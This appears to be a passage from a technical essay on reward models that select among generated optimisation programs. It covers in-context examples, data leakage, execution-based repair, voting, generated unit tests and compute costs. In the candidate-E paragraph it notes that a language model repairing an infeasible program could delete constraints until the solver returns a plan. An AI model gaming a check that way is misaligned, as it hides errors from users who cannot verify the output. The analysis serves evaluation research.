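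The mix of labels in the examples can also affect accuracy. In the code printed with *Activation Reward Models*, the eight examples are a random sample, and each is marked A or B according to which answer is better. If both letters are equally common, there is a 29% chance that at least six of the eight examples will have the same letter. A judge may then favour that letter. If it is normally right 70% of the time but picks the favoured letter regardless in a fifth of cases, its accuracy falls to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%, or 66%.

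If a reward model scores one candidate at a time, too many examples labelled "correct" may instead raise every score. This doesn't affect best-of-N selection, but it would let more candidates pass a confidence threshold like SemOPT's.

The order of the examples is another arbitrary choice, and eight examples can appear in 40,320 orders. Ghosal and colleagues put the most similar example last. They don't report results for other orders, so we don't know how much of the accuracy depends on theirs. Scoring the same candidates with several orders would take little extra work, since nobody has to run any code again.

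Examples can also leak the answer. RetrievalPRM draws its examples from two datasets based on GSM8K and MATH, which are also the sources of two of ProcessBench's four test sets. Zhu and colleagues don't report checking whether the examples include test questions or near copies of them. Leakage can't fully explain their gains, because performance also rose on the other two sets, by 4.4 points on OlympiadBench and 6.4 on Omni-MATH. But it might have contributed to the 9-point gain on GSM8K.

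A leaked answer would do particular harm in optimisation. If the prompt contains a reworded workshop problem with the answer 400, a reward model can mark as correct any candidate that leads to 400, including candidate C. It would then have the main weakness of optimum matching. Keeping each problem and its variants on one side of the split isn't enough unless the split also covers the examples in the prompt.

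### The missing experiment

The way to isolate the scorer is to freeze the candidates. An evaluator samples several programs or formulations per problem, runs the code, records the labels, and doesn't generate anything further. The reward model then scores the same candidates under five conditions:

| Condition | What goes before the problem | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | the starting accuracy |
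| Relevant | a similar problem with a correct and a faulty formulation, both labelled | the full effect of a good example |
| Irrelevant | an unrelated problem with labelled answers | similarity from the mere presence of an example |
| Mislabelled | the relevant example with its two labels swapped | use of the labels from familiarity with the subject |
| Length-matched | neutral text as long as the relevant example | content from the effect of a longer prompt |

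The relevant example is most fairly compared with the length-matched text, because a longer prompt could change the scores by itself. The mislabelled condition is the most informative because it tests whether the reward model uses the labels. If the model learns from them which formulation is faulty, swapping them should lower its accuracy, perhaps to below its level without an example. If accuracy stays as high as with the right labels, the example probably helps by setting the subject or format rather than by teaching the model which formulation is correct.

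To avoid RELIC's difficulty, the evaluator should use the same examples for every candidate for a problem, and should repeat each condition with several sets and orders of examples. The examples should come from problems outside the test and have balanced labels. Recording the kind of mistake in each wrong candidate would also help. An example about a forgotten oven capacity ought to help most with candidates like C. If it helps just as much with candidates that crash, the reward model has probably not learned what the example was meant to teach.

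Comparing two conditions requires counting the pairs that change. Suppose adding relevant examples turns 15% of pairs from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. Pairwise accuracy rises by 5 points, and the other 75% of pairs say nothing about the direction of the effect. McNemar's test uses only the changes:

z = (turned right − turned wrong) / √(turned right + turned wrong)

With 100 independent pairs, the z-statistic is (15 − 10) / √25 = 1.0, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 pairs, it is (150 − 100) / √250, or about 3.2, which chance alone would rarely produce. Reaching the usual cut-off of 1.96 takes about 385 pairs, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size takes about 780.

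These pairs are independent only if they come from different problems. Even with one pair from each of the 284 problems in PARM's four optimisation benchmarks, the same effect would give a z of only 1.7. The experiment therefore needs more problems, with checked reference answers. The evaluator should also report best-of-N accuracy for each condition.

If a reward model like PARM's was trained on prompts that contained examples, removing them later gives it an unfamiliar input, so a drop in accuracy wouldn't prove that the examples had been informative. A fair test would train two versions on the same pairs, one with examples in the prompt and one without, and test each with and without examples. The comparison that matters to a developer is between the two versions, each tested with the kind of prompt it was trained on. RetrievalPRM gained almost 6 points on that comparison in mathematics,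 and PARM's training pairs could be reused to run it for optimisation.

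## What does running the code add to the reward model's score?

Someone labelling training data can compare a program's output with a reference answer, but a user with a new problem doesn't have one. By running the program, the user learns only whether it finishes, what status the solver returns and what value it produces. The five workshop candidates return 400, 450, 400, a crash and "no solution exists", and these results alone don't show that 450 is wrong. A system can still use them to repair failed programs, give a judge more information or see which programs agree.

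### One round of repair in PARM

PARM's full pipeline runs the selected program. If the program fails, the code generator receives the error message and the original problem and writes 16 new programs, from which the code reward model picks one. Fan and colleagues report results with one round of this repair for the Qwen generators. Adding up their four optimisation benchmarks, which have 284 problems, gives these approximate counts:

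| How the formulation and code were chosen | Runs, no repair | Runs, with repair | Right, no repair | Right, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample of each, no reward model | 145 | 181 | 56 | 72 |
| Skywork for both, unadapted | 175 | 203 | 65 | 76 |
| Skywork for both, adapted | 174 | 212 | 73 | 80 |
| Qwen and Skywork, unadapted | 174 | 200 | 68 | 77 |
| Qwen and Skywork, adapted | 184 | 206 | 75 | 76 |

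Without repair, selecting with the reward models gave 9 to 19 more right answers than taking a single sample, but with repair it gave only 4 to 8 more. Repair and selection seem to fix many of the same failures, which makes sense if selection mainly helps by finding programs that run.

On NL4Opt, the adapted reward models' advantage disappears. A single sample with repair solved 53% of the problems, while the adapted reward models with repair solved 50% and 52%. On IndustryOR, repair increased the number of programs that ran from 40 to 56 but left the number of right answers at 9, compared with 14 and 15 for the adapted reward models. The unadapted ones also got 14 and 15, so adaptation made no difference. The largest gap, between 9 and 15, is only 1.3 standard errors.

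It isn't clear whether the repair step used the reference answers. In Fan and colleagues' algorithm, repair continues until a function called IsCorrect, which they don't define, accepts the program. Elsewhere they say that repair starts when code fails to compile or run, and that the comparison with the reference answer comes at the end. If IsCorrect checks the program against the reference answer, the repair step wouldn't work for a user without an answer key.

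The results don't show whether wrong answers triggered repair or only programs that failed to run. With the unadapted Skywork model on NL4Opt, the results with repair had five more running programs but seven more right answers. Repair couldn't add more right answers than running programs if it changed only failed programs, though the difference could also arise if the two sets of results came from separate samples. On IndustryOR, 91 of the 100 single samples would have gone through repair if wrong answers triggered it, yet the number of right answers didn't change, which suggests that they didn't trigger it. The 53% on NL4Opt may therefore be too high for a system in use, which would have no correct answers to check against.

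In the repair step, the generator writes new programs from the original problem, but the reward model scores them against the formulation chosen earlier. If that formulation was candidate B's, a repaired program with the correct ratio would appear not to match it.

### Errors that running doesn't report

When candidate D crashes, the error message usually gives the line and the fault. But candidate B runs without an error, and the solver reports an optimal solution with a value of 450. To find B's mistake, a language model has to reread the problem and notice the ratio it already misread once. This is probably why, in Zhou and colleagues' test, three rounds of self-review repaired 66.7% of the errors exposed by running the code but only 21.4% of the semantic errors. These percentages come from small samples, since their version of IndustryOR has 42 problems and 21.4% is consistent with three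 repairs out of 14.

Self-review hardly changed overall accuracy. The number of problems solved rose from 20 to 23 on IndustryOR but fell from 46 to 44 (of 111) on ComplexLP and from 8 to 7 (of 18) on ComplexOR. The decreases could be due to chance, or the reviews may have broken some correct programs.

Repair can also turn a visible error into a hidden one. Michailidis and colleagues gave language models the problem, their own program and its output, and asked them to approve or correct the program. With Kimi K2 on 164 problems, one round of repair cut the number of crashes, timeouts and similar failures from 37 to 16, but raised the number of programs that ran and gave wrong output from 17 to 31. The model solved seven more problems, but the change could still leave a user without an answer key worse off, because they know not to rely on a crashed program but can't tell wrong output from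 right output. With GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder, repair reduced both kinds of error.

Candidate E shows how this could happen. When the solver reports that no solution exists, a language model can remove the failure either by correcting the hours limit or by deleting constraints until the solver finds a plan.

SemOPT combines running with its reward model by multiplication:

final score = (1 if the code runs after up to three rounds of repair, otherwise 0) × reward score

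The reward score here lies between 0 and 1, so a failed program can't rank above a working one. Applying the logistic function to the scores used earlier for the workshop candidates, and assuming that repair doesn't fix D or E, gives:

| Candidate | Raw score | Reward score | Factor | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
| B | 2.6 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.93 |
| C | 1.8 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.86 |
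| D | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |

B still wins and the pairwise accuracy stays the same, because the rule removes D and E, which this reward model had already ranked last. The rule would help with a reward model that didn't detect D's crash, because D has the same formulation as A and could score as high as A without the rule.

E's factor depends on whether an infeasible result counts as a failure. Zhou and colleagues count it as one, although their definition of the factor covers only whether the code runs. But then every correct program for a problem that really has no solution would get 0.

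### Showing the output to a judge

Another option is to give the program's output to the reward model. Candidate B's output is a plan of fifteen tables and no chairs, but the problem asks for at least two chairs per table. The reward model may detect this more easily than a reversed inequality in the code. The output wouldn't help with candidate C, which returns the right plan.

The largest comparison of this kind concerns general programming. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BIGCODEARENA*, describe a website where people compare programs by two anonymous language models, run them and vote. The team turned about 4,700 of these conversations into BigCodeReward, a benchmark in which a judge must say that the first answer is better, that the second is, or that they tie. Fifteen language models judged the same answers with and without execution output, which could include text logs and screenshots.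 Average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 58.2%. These are some of the results, with the problem-solving tasks shown separately because they involve logic and algorithms:

| Judge | All tasks: code only | All tasks: with output | Problem solving: code only | Problem solving: with output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% | 52.2% | 63.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% | 57.3% | 64.2% |
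| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% | 43.8% | 57.5% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% | 50.7% | 54.5% |

Thirteen judges improved by an average of 5.3 points. The two InternVL3 models got worse, by 7.9 and 10.5 points, but both improved on problem solving. Their largest losses were in creative coding, where the output is often visual, so they may have trouble with images rather than with execution results. An optimisation program normally returns text, so this problem should not arise there.

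In Zhuo and colleagues' results, the average gain in problem solving was 6.5 points, about twice the overall gain, although they say the gains in problem solving were smaller.

The benchmark's labels are votes by people who had seen the programs run, so showing a judge the output gives it more of the information the voters had. Some of the gain may come from predicting which web page people would find more attractive. The benchmark supports giving judges the output, but it doesn't show how many more semantic errors judges would catch with it.

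### Agreement between programs

Correct programs should agree on the optimum, while wrong ones can be wrong in many ways. Michailidis and colleagues use this to choose among constraint models without a reward model. They sample several constraint models, run them all, and keep the first one that returned the most frequent solution. If none of them returns a solution, they keep the first one sampled.

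In the workshop example, programs A and C return the same plan, B returns a different one, and D and E return none. Voting picks A, whereas the reward model picked B. Voting can't separate programs that return the same plan, so it would have picked C if C had come before A. If the language model usually misreads the ratio, most candidates will resemble B, and voting will pick B's answer, 450.

Adding the reward scores of all programs that give the same answer combines voting with the reward model. The answer 400 gets 0.89 + 0.86 = 1.75 and 450 gets 0.93, so the total selects the correct answer, 400, even though the reward model scored a program for 450 highest. In another sample, one correct program with a high score could outweigh several low-scoring programs that share a wrong answer.

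Voting on whole solutions can select a wrong plan when a problem has several equally good ones. Suppose three correct programs each give the long shift to a different worker, and two wrong programs return the same plan. The wrong plan wins with two votes because each correct plan gets only one. Voting on the optimal value would avoid this, although a wrong formulation that happened to have the same optimal value would then add a vote for the right answer.

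Michailidis and colleagues reach up to 91% accuracy by combining methods, compared with at most 75% for a single attempt without worked examples. The combined methods include retrieved examples, reasoning models and self-verification as well as voting, so voting alone doesn't explain the gain. The OR-PRM study is better evidence of what voting can do, because a vote among the programs that ran did almost as well as the reward model.

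### Tests written by a language model

For ordinary code, a language model can also write tests. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CodeRM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write them. Each test is a set of inputs with expected outputs, and a program passes a test only if every output matches. The system runs all the candidate programs on all the tests and keeps the one that passes the most tests.

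The team compared this with choosing at random and with ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model that returns a number:

| Benchmark | Model that wrote the programs | Random choice | Reward model | CodeRM-8B's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Plus | Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 62.2% | 72.0% |
| HumanEval Plus | GPT-4o-mini | 83.0% | 83.5% | 86.4% |
| MBPP Plus | Llama3-8B | 49.2% | 48.4% | 66.7% |
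| MBPP Plus | GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 69.0% | 75.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama3-8B | 12.0% | 13.1% | 15.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o-mini | 34.8% | 36.3% | 39.2% |

Generated tests did better than the reward model, ArmoRM, in every row of the table, and ArmoRM did worse than chance on MBPP Plus. But ArmoRM was a weak baseline. CodeScaler, which was trained using executed programs, selected solutions about as well as a different method that used eight generated tests.

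The tests are often wrong. A single test from CodeRM-8B rejected 38.6% of correct programs and accepted 11.2% of incorrect ones on HumanEval Plus. With 100 tests combined, the rates were 22.7% and 16.5%. These error rates overstate the harm to selection, because every correct program fails a test that expects the wrong output, so they all lose the same point. Such a test does harm when an incorrect program makes the same mistake and gains a point. Ma and colleagues make this more likely by giving the test writer a candidate program along with the problem, since the writer may copy the program's mistake.

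Writing more tests helped most on the hardest problems, apart from those that no candidate had solved. More candidates didn't always help. In one comparison that used programs written by Llama3-70B, accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew, perhaps because a few wrong programs happened to pass many tests.

Tests like these don't carry over easily to optimisation. Michailidis and colleagues point out that the expected output of a constraint model is its solution, which nobody knows in advance. A partial test is still possible, because a formulation should reject some plans and allow others:

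- Fifteen tables and no chairs should be rejected, but B allows it.
- No tables and 41 chairs should be rejected, but C allows it.
- Ten tables and 20 chairs should be allowed, but E rejects it.

The test writer can write any of these tests without knowing that the best profit is 400, but must read the ratio correctly. A language model that made B's mistake could therefore write a test that B passes.

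### Reading and running in software projects

In larger software projects, generated tests have less of an advantage. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model to judge attempts to fix reported problems without running any new tests. It reads the full record of a coding agent's work and returns the probability that the fix succeeds. On SWE-bench Verified, it chose among 32 attempts per task by two Qwen models:

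| Method | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless, runs generated tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, runs generated tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE, reads the attempt | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM, reads the attempt | 62.0% | 74.6% |

In DeepSWE, reading the agent's record and running tests worked about equally well, so reading has no general advantage. SWE-RM's lead probably comes from more and better training data and from its ability to read much longer records. A reward model that doesn't run code itself may still see execution results, because the agent can run commands while it works and the record can include their output.

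Shum and colleagues also combined scores and tests to train a coding model. The reward is the score, between 0 and 1, plus 1 if the fix passes the tests. An unfinished attempt loses 0.5. A passing fix with a score of 0.1 gets 1.1, which is more than a failing fix with a score of 0.9 gets. The score therefore only separates attempts with the same test result, much as SemOPT's reward model separates programs that run.

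The combined reward produced a model that solved 54.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The difference is 15 tasks out of 500, or about one standard error, but the combined reward also led by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks. Adding a score can also hurt performance. A model trained with a reward model that was good at selection but gave unreliable probabilities scored only 12.0% on one of those benchmarks, compared with 20.0% for tests alone.

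### What running costs

Reading a program takes a fairly predictable amount of time, but running one can take seconds or hours. Michailidis and colleagues first stopped each program after 10 seconds, then raised the limit to 30 minutes for their final experiment because some modelling frameworks were slower on some data. Running 32 candidates one after another could take just over five minutes with the first limit and 16 hours with the second. A short limit saves time but fails correct programs that run slowly. By comparison, CodeScaler scored its candidates in about a tenth of the time that generated tests took.

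Generated code also needs to run in an isolated environment, or sandbox, so that it can't damage other systems. Zhuo and colleagues had to install the packages each program required. They built a local system for their automated benchmark because the remote sandboxes were slow and limited the number of requests. They say they can't fully rule out malicious code even with these precautions. In software projects, each task also needs suitable tests, and Shum and colleagues note that the need for reliable tests limits the usable training data.

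Reading a coding agent's attempts also takes computing resources, because the attempts can be long. A reward model limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the attempts by Shum and colleagues' agent, compared with 99.5% when the limit was 128,000.

A reward score can reduce these costs by deciding where to spend effort, as SemOPT's confidence threshold does. Without the threshold, running the search on every NL4Opt problem took about 2.6 times as many language-model calls and improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Zhou and colleagues also compared SemOPT with an exhaustive search that used 84 calls per problem:

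| Benchmark | Exhaustive search, 84 calls | SemOPT | SemOPT's average calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 89.7% | 87.9% | 10.2 |
| ComplexLP | 83.8% | 82.9% | 13.6 |
| ComplexOR | 66.7% | 66.7% | 15.9 |

The saving is smaller on hard problems, where SemOPT has to search more often. On the hardest problems from the three benchmarks, SemOPT averaged 25.1 calls and 32.3 seconds and solved 67.1%. Beam search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each stage, took 30 calls and 38.9 seconds and solved 63.3%. These percentages fit a set of 79 problems, so SemOPT's lead would be only three problems.

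A reward model can also filter candidates before anyone runs them. With a 10-second limit per program, running only the eight highest-scoring of 32 programs takes at most 80 seconds instead of 320. Filtering is easier than picking a winner, because a correct program only has to be among those kept. In the workshop example, the reward model's top three are B, A and C, and taking the most common output of those three gives 400. The filter can't be too strict, since keeping only the top candidate would mean choosing B, which is wrong.
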